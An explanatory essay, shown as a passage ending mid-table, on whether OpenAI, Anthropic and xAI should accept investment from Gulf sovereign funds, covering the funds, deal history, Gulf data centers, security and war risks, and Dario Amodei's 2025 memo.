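# Should frontier AI labs take money from Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states?

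## Which Gulf funds have invested in which AI labs

Frontier labs train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Funds owned by Gulf monarchies hold shares in three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The monarchies are the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and, in xAI's case, Saudi Arabia. Most of these investments date from 2024 or later, and people inside and outside the companies have argued over whether to accept them.

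The labs need outside capital because they commit to computing power long before customers pay for it. Training a model occupies a huge number of specialised chips for months, and serving it to users takes more. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists compute, distribution and capital as the three requirements for meeting demand. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, based on Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) uses the final prospectus to put all of the company's commitments at roughly $900 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Much of the money raised so far is available to meet these commitments. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised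 $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it.

Sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, are among the few investors that can put several billion dollars into a single deal. In the Gulf monarchies, these funds answer to the ruling family, so their investments are hard to separate from decisions by the state.

People debating "Gulf money" often conflate three kinds of business, any of which a lab can do without the others. A lab can sell shares to a Gulf fund, which gives the fund a claim on profits and, depending on the terms, a vote or a board seat. It can build or rent data centers in the Gulf, which puts advanced chips, and perhaps the trained models, on a foreign state's territory. Or it can sell AI services to Gulf governments and companies, as it does to customers elsewhere.

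American law treats a stake in an AI lab differently from a data center abroad. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American companies for national security risk. It can impose conditions, and the president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell. CFIUS can review some minority stakes in companies with sensitive technology if they bring a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a role in decisions about the technology. Passive stakes, which bring none of these, generally fall outside its authority. The main American control on data centers abroad is the licensing of chip exports.

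OpenAI, under its chief executive Sam Altman, takes capital from Gulf governments and is planning data centers with them, including the Stargate UAE site in Abu Dhabi. In a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for selling shares to Gulf funds while keeping data centers out of the region. Others think the labs should refuse the money.

### The funds and who controls them

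MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, is the only Gulf investor with stakes in all three labs. The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched it in 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs it, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Sheikh Tahnoon is a brother of the UAE's president and also chairs G42, whose past links to Chinese firms worried US officials.

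Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and wants it to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Some of that can be other investors' money. MGX closed its first fund with $49 billion in commitments from investors, $4 billion above its target, as Varghese reported in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026). Mubadala is a conventional sovereign wealth fund, chaired since 2023 by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, another of the president's brothers.

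The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) manages more than $580 billion, according to Darasha in *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Qatar's emir appoints the QIA's board.

Saudi Arabia's main fund is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the country's prime minister and day-to-day ruler. PIF set up the AI company Humain in May 2025 and at first owned all of it. The state oil company Aramco has since bought 49% and will put in about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, while PIF keeps 51% (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). Humain therefore remains under state control. Kingdom Holding, another Saudi investor in the labs, is a listed company controlled by Prince Alwaleed bin Talal. PIF bought a stake of about 17% in it in 2022.

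### The investments, 2024 to 2026

Gulf investors acquired their first large stake in Anthropic from the estate of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which agreed in March 2024 to sell most of its Anthropic shares for $884 million. A Mubadala affiliate bought about $500 million worth, according to court filings. The proceeds went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic. Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers.

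In September 2025, Anthropic sold new shares to the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which it listed among the significant investors in its Series F funding round (Anthropic, 2025). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) describes Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as capital that the company "had previously ignored". Semafor is harsher, reporting that Anthropic had ruled the money out on national security and moral grounds, then backtracked.

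MGX entered the next round, in February 2026, as a co-lead investor. The round also included state money from outside the Gulf, as GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, led it with the investment firm Coatue (GIC, 2026). Anthropic (2026) named MGX as a significant investor in the $65 billion Series H in May and did not name QIA, but Darasha reported that QIA had taken part, as it had in both earlier rounds.

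MGX has a longer history with OpenAI. It joined the lab's $6.6 billion round in October 2024 and co-led the $122 billion round of March 2026, which Varghese describes as MGX's fifth follow-on investment. MGX has not published its share of the 2026 round, but OpenAI had announced in February that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank were supplying $110 billion. If those amounts did not change, the remaining investors, including MGX, put in about $12 billion in total.

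In January 2025 MGX also became one of the first equity funders of Stargate, a venture to build data centers for OpenAI in the United States. This investment helps pay for OpenAI's computing power but does not itself give MGX shares in OpenAI.

Several Gulf investors backed xAI, Elon Musk's lab, early on. MGX, QIA and Kingdom Holding joined its $6 billion round in December 2024. MGX invested again in the $20 billion Series E, according to Aletihad (2026), a UAE newspaper, and so did QIA. Humain also invested and disclosed the amount, $3 billion, which few of the others have done.

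By early December 2026 the main known investments were these:

| Date | Company | Gulf investor | Deal | Total raised | Valuation | Gulf investor's own amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2024 | Anthropic | Mubadala affiliate | Existing shares, from FTX's estate | $884 million | Not applicable | About $500 million (court filings) |
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI | MGX | Funding round | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Undisclosed |
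| Dec 2024 | xAI | MGX, QIA, Kingdom Holding | Series C | $6 billion | Not announced | Undisclosed |
| Jan 2025 | Stargate | MGX | Founding equity | Up to $500 billion planned | Not applicable | Undisclosed |
| Sept 2025 | Anthropic | QIA | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | Undisclosed |
| Jan 2026 | xAI | MGX, QIA, Humain | Series E | $20 billion | Not announced | Humain: $3 billion (its own figure); others undisclosed |
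| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | MGX, QIA | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | Undisclosed |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | MGX | Funding round | $122 billion | $852 billion | Undisclosed; probably under $12 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | MGX, QIA | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | Undisclosed |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, owner of xAI | PIF | Holding after stock market listing | $75 billion | About $1.78 trillion | $26.38 billion at the end of June (PIF's disclosure) |
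| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | MGX | First part of autumn round | $11 billion so far | $1.25 trillion (press reports) | Undisclosed |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | MGX | Stock market listing | About $81 billion | About $1.5 trillion | Undisclosed; the purchase itself is a press report |

The totals are mostly public but the Gulf portions mostly are not, so adding up the "total raised" column would reveal very little about how much the Gulf has invested in the labs.

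### Saudi holdings in xAI and SpaceX

None of these rounds brought a Saudi state fund directly into OpenAI or Anthropic. Saudi money went into xAI, which Musk merged into his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026. The merger valued the AI business at $250 billion, and EnterpriseAM's *MGX is in on Anthropic as the AI company races OpenAI* puts SpaceX's valuation before its listing at $1.25 trillion. On those numbers, AI made up about a fifth of the combined company, so SpaceX shareholders now hold a diluted stake in a frontier lab.

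Kingdom Holding and Prince Alwaleed's private office together disclosed 0.63% of SpaceX, worth roughly $8 billion at that price. PIF had a larger holding of about 154 million shares at the end of June, according to CairoScene's *Saudi PIF Discloses $26.38 Billion Stake in SpaceX* (2026). At the listing price of $135 a share, those shares were worth nearly $21 billion, or a little over 1% of the company. The position matters more to PIF than to SpaceX because by November it made up about 80% of the fund's US stock portfolio, according to Ehsan's *Saudi Arabia’s Wealth Fund Has 80% of Its U.S. Stock Portfolio* (2026).

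Asharq Al-Awsat's *Gulf Investors Shape Wall Street’s Biggest-Ever IPO* (2026) calls Gulf investors the backbone of SpaceX's listing. PIF's holding is big enough to make that plausible, but a share count at the end of June does not distinguish the shares the fund bought in the offering from any it already owned.

### The stakes at Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, began trading on November 19, 2026, and closed that day at $97.17. Varghese reported that an MGX spokesperson had told Bloomberg the firm's stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the close. MGX had also bought more shares in the offering.

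The $20 billion is a paper profit, and MGX has not disclosed the value of its whole stake. The stake must be worth more than $20 billion, since the profit excludes what MGX paid. The closing price valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, so MGX must own more than 1% of the company. Calculating its exact share would require its purchase prices, which are private. The shares fell to $88.91 at the next day's close, which would have reduced the profit by at least $1.7 billion.

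Other outside investors hold far larger stakes in Anthropic. Zinner puts Amazon's at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, both in shares without a general vote. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic privately sold another $26 billion of stock to seven chip or technology companies, none from the Gulf. Shares sold to the public carry votes, but a single share owned by the founders' company has 50.1% of the general vote, and all the other voting shares together have 49.9%. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four. QIA's gain and the size of its stake remain undisclosed.

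### OpenAI's autumn 2026 round

OpenAI went back to investors in September 2026, after postponing its listing. It wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion before the new money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). On October 5, Bloomberg reported that MGX was discussing a group of UAE funds that might invest as much as $10 billion, a third of the total. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that a lead investor normally negotiates the price with the company, but OpenAI had no lead investor and presented the price as fixed.

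By the end of October, some investors had cut their commitments during a fall in AI stocks, and OpenAI had lowered its target to about $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026). A week later, the company took in a first $11 billion at a lower valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors told Reuters that MGX and SoftBank had taken part, but Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) gives no amount for either.

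The round was still open in early December. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a December 1 Financial Times report that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit and was struggling to raise the rest of the money. One financial adviser spoke of "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors.

It is therefore unknown whether the UAE group became the largest investor, as the October talks suggested it might. If the group had paid the full $10 billion, SoftBank and everyone else would have contributed only $1 billion of the first payment. Either the UAE funds put in less than the figure under discussion, some of their money had not yet arrived, or SoftBank's part was small. If the group eventually supplies $10 billion and OpenAI raises no more than its reduced target, the UAE's share of the round will have grown from a third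 to at least half.

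## OpenAI's case for partnership with Gulf governments

OpenAI and Altman argue that Gulf governments should be able to fund frontier AI, host its data centers and use it throughout their administrations. The company made this a public programme in May 2025. By then its leaders had been arguing among themselves about money from foreign states for about eight years.

### The "countries plan" and Neom

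Much of what is known about the early disputes comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman, published in the New Yorker in April 2026. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley outlined ways to avoid an arms race, such as a coalition of labs working with an international body modelled on NATO. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, wanted to know how this would help the company raise money and win. Several people told the magazine that Brockman proposed that OpenAI make money by playing governments, including China's and Russia's, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war.

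Staff called this the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, described it as a prisoner's dilemma "where all of the nations need to give us funding", because a government that refused would fear what its rivals were buying. Executives raised the idea with at least one potential donor, then dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley believed Altman gave more weight to losing staff than to the danger of war between great powers.

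Brockman says he never seriously considered auctioning AI models to governments. An OpenAI representative told the New Yorker that people had only discussed, at a high level, how to encourage cooperation between nations, along the lines of a space station, and that any stronger description was "utterly ridiculous". Clark works for a competitor, so his account should be treated with some caution. Still, employees threatened to resign over the idea, so at least some of them must have thought that the executives were serious.

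In January 2018, Altman presented a plan for a cryptocurrency that people could redeem for the services of a future AI. His audience included billionaires and Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI. The plan again raised the question of who would end up with the technology, and Amodei wondered in his notes whether Vladimir Putin would own some of the tokens.

Altman's first interest in the Gulf was Saudi Arabia. He met Mohammed bin Salman in 2016 and, Hedley says, later called him a friend. In September 2018, according to Hedley's notes, Altman was trying to decide whether OpenAI would ever accept tens of billions of dollars from PIF. The following month a Saudi hit squad, reportedly on bin Salman's orders, killed Jamal Khashoggi, a Washington Post journalist who had criticised the government. A week later, news broke that Altman had joined the advisory board of Neom, the city bin Salman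 hoped to build in the desert.

Clark recalls telling Altman that he could not be on that board. By Clark's account, Altman first replied that Jared Kushner, Donald Trump's son-in-law, had assured him the Saudis were not responsible. Altman does not recall this, and Kushner says the two were not in contact at the time. Altman left the board as the prince's role became clearer. A policy consultant he asked for advice told the New Yorker that Altman still wanted to know whether he could take the prince's money, and that Altman asked about export controls and sanctions rather than whether it would be wrong. No public record shows PIF investing directly in OpenAI since.

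### The chip venture

Altman then turned to the UAE, praising it on a visit to Abu Dhabi in June 2023 for having discussed AI "since before it was cool". That autumn he began recruiting for a venture to relieve the shortage of AI chips. The New Yorker calls the venture ChipCo, while GZERO Media gives its code name as Tigris. One OpenAI board member believed Altman had begun all this without the board's knowledge.

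Altman floated the idea of using Middle Eastern money to pay the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to build dozens of chip plants within a few years and run them, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in eNCA's *OpenAI chief looking to raise trillions to reshape semiconductor sector*. *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024), a New York Times article republished by Oman Observer, described the plan in more detail, drawing on nine people close to the discussions. The UAE would pay for several plants, at up to $43 billion each. TSMC's manufacturing costs would fall, Nvidia could sell more chips, and OpenAI and other companies would install those chips in new data centers. Some of these would be in the UAE, which had spare electricity when American developers were struggling to find enough. OpenAI discussed the funding with MGX.

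The Journal reported that the project could cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that he had never said OpenAI was raising $7 trillion, and that his post on X suggesting $8 trillion was a joke about misinformation. In the same interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he defended the thinking behind the venture. He argued that demand for phones is limited because most people need only one, whereas demand for computing power, like demand for energy, depends on its price. He said people would have AI read their email all day if computing were cheap, but might save it for curing cancer if it were expensive.

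Altman's denial does not settle what he said in private. Two people briefed on a meeting at TSMC told the Times that he had given the company's executives the $7 trillion figure, for 36 chip plants and additional data centers over many years. At $43 billion each, the plants would have cost about $1.5 trillion, so most of the total must have been for other things. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had never considered multitrillion-dollar projects and was exploring hundreds of billions, though the world might spend trillions over several decades. Altman may have been estimating what the world would need rather than asking for the full amount, but TSMC's executives took it as a proposal and thought it absurd, since even a few extra plants would be a very risky investment. Critics made similar points in public, and *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*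 (Daniel, 2024) quotes Altman as replying that they could help "secure our collective future" or write newsletters predicting failure.

Altman could not dismiss Washington so easily, because the venture needed approval from the officials who oversee export controls. Meanwhile, in February 2024, he told the UAE's AI minister that the country could be a "regulatory sandbox", where people would try out new AI systems before governments settled on rules, and could later lead the writing of global ones (Newman, 2024, *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI*).

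Some officials in the Biden administration feared that the project would give China a back door to American technology. Altman answered in September 2024 that China would work with the UAE if the United States did not. The administration partly accepted this argument, and the same month President Biden and the UAE's president told their officials to draft a memorandum on cooperation in AI. But the administration withheld approval for Altman's venture, and a leader at the Department of Commerce told him, according to the New Yorker, "We're not going to be building advanced chips in the U.A.E." OpenAI scaled down its ambitions and began to promote data centers in the United States first.

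Some of the distrust concerned Altman himself. He had explored getting a security clearance to join classified discussions of AI policy. A staff member at RAND, a research organisation that helped with the process, objected that he was seeking "hundreds of billions of dollars" from foreign governments and that the UAE had given him a car. Altman withdrew from the process. When the New Yorker asked what Sheikh Tahnoon had given him, he declined to list the gifts, but said that OpenAI requires him to disclose to the company every gift from a potential business partner. OpenAI can use these disclosures to check for conflicts of interest, but officials and the public cannot see them.

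### Stargate UAE and the argument about China

The Trump administration rescinded Biden's restrictions on AI chip exports in May 2025. On May 7 OpenAI launched a programme called OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI helps a government build data centers and adapt ChatGPT for its citizens, and in return the government invests in Stargate. The UAE became the first partner two weeks later.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, roughly the power output of a large nuclear reactor, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The UAE would also invest in Stargate's American sites and make ChatGPT available nationwide. The cluster is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus that G42 is leading with American partners. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as the largest such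 deployment outside the United States.

OpenAI argues that very few countries can afford to develop their own frontier models, so the rest will depend on a foreign supplier, and it would rather that supplier were American. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a forum in Malaysia that "Infrastructure is destiny", Fortune (2025) reported. Chris Lehane, who runs its global affairs, spoke of bringing as many countries as possible "onto the U.S. rails" in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). TechSpot's *Sam Altman defends Trump's AI chip deals with UAE and Saudi Arabia* quotes a blunter defense from Altman. After David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that he was perplexed by criticism of the Gulf chip deals, Altman called the deals "an extremely smart thing for you all to do" and said he was sorry that "naive people" were giving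 the administration grief.

An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argues that China was short of AI chips itself and could not make more, so every chip it sent to the Gulf would be one fewer for its own companies. This is a good answer to the claim that Chinese hardware would have replaced American hardware in 2025, but a weaker answer to the wider claim about American "rails", which include models as well as chips. Chinese developers publish capable models that anyone can download, and a Gulf company can run them on chips from any country.

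OpenAI's argument about competition with China is a better argument for selling services to the Gulf than for building data centers there. To keep Gulf customers from choosing Chinese models, OpenAI could sell them access to models running in Texas. The reasons for building in Abu Dhabi are spare electricity, the investment that comes with the deal, and many governments' wish to keep their data at home.

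### Could the chips or the models leak?

Critics of Gulf data centers worry that Chinese companies could obtain the chips or use them remotely, and that someone could steal the models.

The UAE's history gives some grounds for this. Its telecoms networks depend heavily on equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and the New Yorker mentions reports that American technology had already leaked from the UAE to Beijing. G42's Chinese links were among the reasons officials were concerned. Sihao Huang, a technology fellow at RAND, told the Times that researchers had found evidence that some Emirati universities were working with Chinese ones tied to China's military. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, complained in May 2025 that nobody had explained how the Saudis and Emiratis would keep the chips out of the Chinese Communist Party's hands.

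Sacks has continued to reject the idea that selling a chip to the UAE is like selling it to China, most recently in remarks covered in Combs's *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (2026). The UAE did make a substantial concession by agreeing to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to a Reuters report carried as The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). How much this reduces the risk depends on how well American officials can check who is using the chips, which is harder than counting them.

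The most important part of a model to protect is its weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model without OpenAI. In a May 2025 security paper, OpenAI promised to approve every person with access to its models, use hardware-based protections and encryption, and assess the risks each time it deploys a new model. It acknowledged that some advanced models may be too risky for certain locations, and made it a principle to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

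If OpenAI follows the paper, a thief in Abu Dhabi might be able to steal only its less dangerous models. That would answer much of the objection. The weakness is that OpenAI makes the decision itself, even though the country's state company is its shareholder, landlord and customer.

The paper points to cooperation with the US government as a further safeguard. But the New Yorker, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sheikh Tahnoon bought a stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company for half a billion dollars four days before Trump's inauguration. The timing does not prove that the purchase influenced the decision on chips, but it makes the administration's approval weaker evidence that the deal is safe.

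### Who controls the data center?

Encryption and staff checks do little to stop a host government from seizing a data center. The New Yorker raises the possibility that a Gulf monarchy could seize an American company's data center and train unusually powerful models there. A former OpenAI executive told the magazine that the Abu Dhabi project was "the most reckless thing that has been done". In his memo, Amodei also objects to data centers in the region on security grounds.

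OpenAI does not answer this directly in its public case. Keeping the largest sites in America would limit what a host government could seize, and the American suppliers could presumably stop providing spare parts and software, though a cluster already in place might run for a long time without them. A government could also have leverage without seizing anything. If OpenAI came to rely on Abu Dhabi to serve customers across the region, a threat to restrict power or permits might be enough. OpenAI advertises that the site could serve up to half the world's population, which makes the project attractive but also means that many people could come to depend on it.

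War has proved the more immediate danger. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, in retaliation for the American and Israeli attack on Iran. Amazon confirmed the damage (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*) and advised customers to move their computing out of the region. The strikes knocked out two of the three groups of data centers that make up Amazon's UAE region. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon. The article cites the Uptime Institute in calling this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. When one data center fails, cloud companies have others take over its work, but losing several at once can leave too little capacity. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September.

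In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE could be the next target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Emirati officials have since been rethinking the campus. The first phase will probably go ahead with added protection, but Reuters' sources expect the rest to be spread across a network of sites around the country, some underground and some with air defenses. G42 said work was going as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress".

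OpenAI's 2025 security paper covers physical security, insiders and cyberattacks, but does not discuss missiles or drones. The strikes badly weaken the case for hosting important computing capacity in the Gulf, at least until the new defenses are in place. They have little bearing on the case for accepting Gulf investment, since the money can pay for data centers in Texas.

### "Democratic AI" in a monarchy

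OpenAI presents its partnerships as a way to spread what it calls democratic AI. OpenAI (2025) defined this as AI that protects democratic principles, including people's freedom to choose how they use it, free competition, and safeguards against governments using it "to amass control". But Sherwood News pointed out that Saudi Arabia and the UAE are monarchies with a history of human rights violations.

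Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42 on a ChatGPT for the Emirati government, tailored to the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the country, with restrictions on content that Emirati law prohibits.

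On the day that report appeared, OpenAI published its rules for local versions of ChatGPT in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). The company rules out helping any customer with persecution or mass surveillance. Local versions may change ChatGPT's language and tone but not the balance of facts. When the law requires the chatbot to leave something out, it must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

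These are real limits, and telling users about an omission is better than hiding it. But OpenAI's promises about facts and omissions apply to products that it offers directly to consumers. They might not cover a version built for a government's own use, which is the version whose politics are in question. Even if OpenAI keeps every promise, the chatbot would openly decline to discuss what the monarchy forbids. Such a chatbot may be more useful to Emiratis than none, or than a Chinese one, but it falls far short of the definition of democratic AI that OpenAI gave in 2025.

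### The Abu Dhabi agreements of November 2026

Neither the war nor these criticisms slowed the partnership. On November 2, 2026, Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, who watched him sign four agreements. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a report from the state news agency, describes them:

- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations, including decisions about investment and trading.
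- Abu Dhabi's government is turning some of its regulations into a form that AI can apply, so that the models can help officials assess applications for permits and certificates.
- Mubadala will use the models to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks.
- Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will work with OpenAI for five years to bring its models to Emirati government bodies, companies and schools.

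The government project already operates on a small scale, for food imports. Stanciuc (2026) also reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. This is mundane administrative work, which supports OpenAI's claim that Gulf governments want AI for much the same reasons as others do. Altman said the partnership rested on "a shared commitment to safety, accessibility and responsible innovation". He did not repeat the language about democracy in that statement.

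*OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds were discussing taking part in OpenAI's autumn funding round while the company was signing these deals. There is no public evidence that either depended on the other. Still, OpenAI was negotiating with the same few state institutions over money, customers and computing capacity at once, which would make it hard to refuse any one of their requests.

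The agreements also mean that OpenAI has to decide now which of its models are safe to keep in the UAE. Both the ADNOC system and the food-import project run on computers there, and a computer needs a copy of a model's weights to run it. The announcement refers only to "GPT models" and "frontier technology", without naming a version.

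## Anthropic's case for taking the money but not the data centers

Amodei opposes large data centers in the Gulf but thinks Anthropic can sell shares to Gulf funds, as long as the funds get only a financial return. He gave his reasons to staff in July 2025, when an Abu Dhabi fund had already owned part of Anthropic for more than a year.

### The FTX shares

FTX bought shares in Anthropic for $500 million in 2021 and went bankrupt the following year. According to a March 2024 CNBC report republished by Newsio, FTX held about 8% of Anthropic, worth more than $1 billion at the company's latest valuation at the time, $18.4 billion. The shares carried no votes. Anthropic's founders were not running the sale of the shares, but they could challenge buyers. They told the bankers they would not accept Saudi money, and one source said Anthropic executives cited national security. The founders did not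 plan to object to other sovereign wealth funds, including Mubadala.

A Mubadala affiliate was one of the buyers. Its roughly $500 million went to FTX's creditors, so the sale is weak evidence of whether Anthropic needed Gulf capital. But it shows that Anthropic's leaders were willing to have a Gulf state as a non-voting shareholder 16 months before the memo.

Anthropic did not publicly explain why it treated Saudi Arabia and the UAE differently. CNBC suggested that Anthropic might be worried about military uses of its technology, and noted that Saudi Arabia was growing closer to China. But the UAE also had close ties to China. CNBC also mentioned the killing of Jamal Khashoggi, which sets Saudi Arabia apart but is a human rights issue more than an American security one. In his newsletter, the technology analyst Benedict Evans gave human rights as the reason for Anthropic's earlier refusal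 (Evans (2025)).

### "Machines of Loving Grace"

In October 2024 Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay on how AI might cure diseases, reduce poverty and strengthen democracy. He wrote that democracies must "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world", so that authoritarian states could not overpower them and would find it harder to abuse their own people. In Daily Maverick's (2024) summary of his view, the technology's promise would come to nothing unless constitutional democracies prevailed.

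Amodei called his strategy an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of AI chips and the equipment that makes them, and keep both from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it.

The essay does not discuss who should own shares in AI companies. A Gulf fund could hold a passive stake in Anthropic without obtaining any chips, so the memo does not directly contradict the essay. The two still conflict indirectly, because a company that needs an autocratic government's money has a reason to care what that government wants, and may be less willing to help democracies set terms that the government dislikes.

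### The memo of July 20, 2025

In a Slack memo obtained by WIRED, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

Amodei began by writing that there was "easily $100B or more" of capital in the Middle East, and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier", according to a passage quoted by Oladimeji (2025) in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*. That is nearly thirty times the $3.5 billion Anthropic had raised in its funding round that March, which valued the company at $61.5 billion, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio as *Anthropic in talks to raise fresh capital at 170 billion valuation* (2025). Amodei presented Gulf money as a large advantage but did not claim that Anthropic needed it to survive.

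Amodei accepted that the investments would enrich "dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, as The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports. He is right about that, but few critics would defend such a broad principle. Anthropic could follow a narrower rule, such as not selling shares to autocratic governments, and it had already applied one to Saudi Arabia.

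The harm he conceded has also grown with Anthropic's value, which has given MGX a paper profit of about $20 billion. MGX would have made some of that anyway by investing the money elsewhere, but few other investments did as well.

Amodei's main defense was that a "purely financial" investment, which would give the shareholder only money, differs from control over the AI supply chain. Anthropic had opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because he expected AI to become the most powerful technology in the world. He thought an authoritarian government with the hardware to run it might gain military dominance or leverage over democracies.

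Taking Gulf money does differ from building data centers in the Gulf, because a government can seize a data center on its own territory, while a fund with non-voting shares in an American company has nothing comparable to seize. Taking only the money offers less protection against influence, since an investor can have influence without control.

Amodei warned that investors could gain soft power through the implicit promise of investing again, which would make their later requests harder to refuse. He also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest possible investments without agreeing to some of the things it opposed. He proposed to find out how much it could raise without agreeing to them, which he expected to be many billions, and then "hold firm" if the investors asked for more.

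The FTX sale had created little of this pressure because Anthropic was not asking Mubadala's affiliate for money. Once Anthropic was raising money in the Gulf every few months, it could lose the next investment by refusing. The memo, as reported, left the decision to the executives who would need that money. It did not cap the Gulf's share of the company or give the decision to anyone outside management. CFIUS would not generally be a check on passive stakes either.

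Amodei blamed the situation on a failure to agree on common rules. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* quotes him as writing that, with no authority to block big data centers in the Middle East, companies had entered a "race to the bottom" in which they gained by "getting deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". He said Anthropic's rivals typically held that they could outsource even their largest training runs to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. He argued that Anthropic now had to make up some of the resulting disadvantage in a less objectionable way.

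This was unfair to OpenAI's stated position of keeping the most advanced AI infrastructure in America. But Amodei had reason to doubt that this position would last, since OpenAI could change it by itself.

He expected people to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, and complained that the media were always looking for it while being "very stupid" about the substance. He thought it was consistent for a company to argue that nobody should be allowed to do something, then reluctantly do it once the ban had failed and everyone else was doing it.

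Anthropic's public statement to WIRED was milder. The company said it still believed the supply chain for frontier AI should be in the United States, and that AI could also bring commercial benefits to other regions, including the Middle East.

### When is it consistent to do what you wanted to ban?

People often support rules they would not follow alone. Someone can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money, because a single donation would cost them a lot and achieve very little. An example with two companies shows when the same reasoning applies to Gulf money.

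Suppose Lab A and Lab B each decide whether to take it. Every time a lab takes the money, both labs lose 2 points, because both dislike strengthening autocracies. A lab that refuses while its rival accepts falls behind and loses another 3 points. A lab that accepts while its rival refuses gains a lead. If both accept, neither gets ahead. Lab A's score then depends on how much it values a lead:

| Value of a lead | Neither takes the money | Only Lab A takes it | Only Lab B takes it | Both take it |
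|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0 | +1 | −5 | −4 |
| 1 point | 0 | −1 | −5 | −4 |

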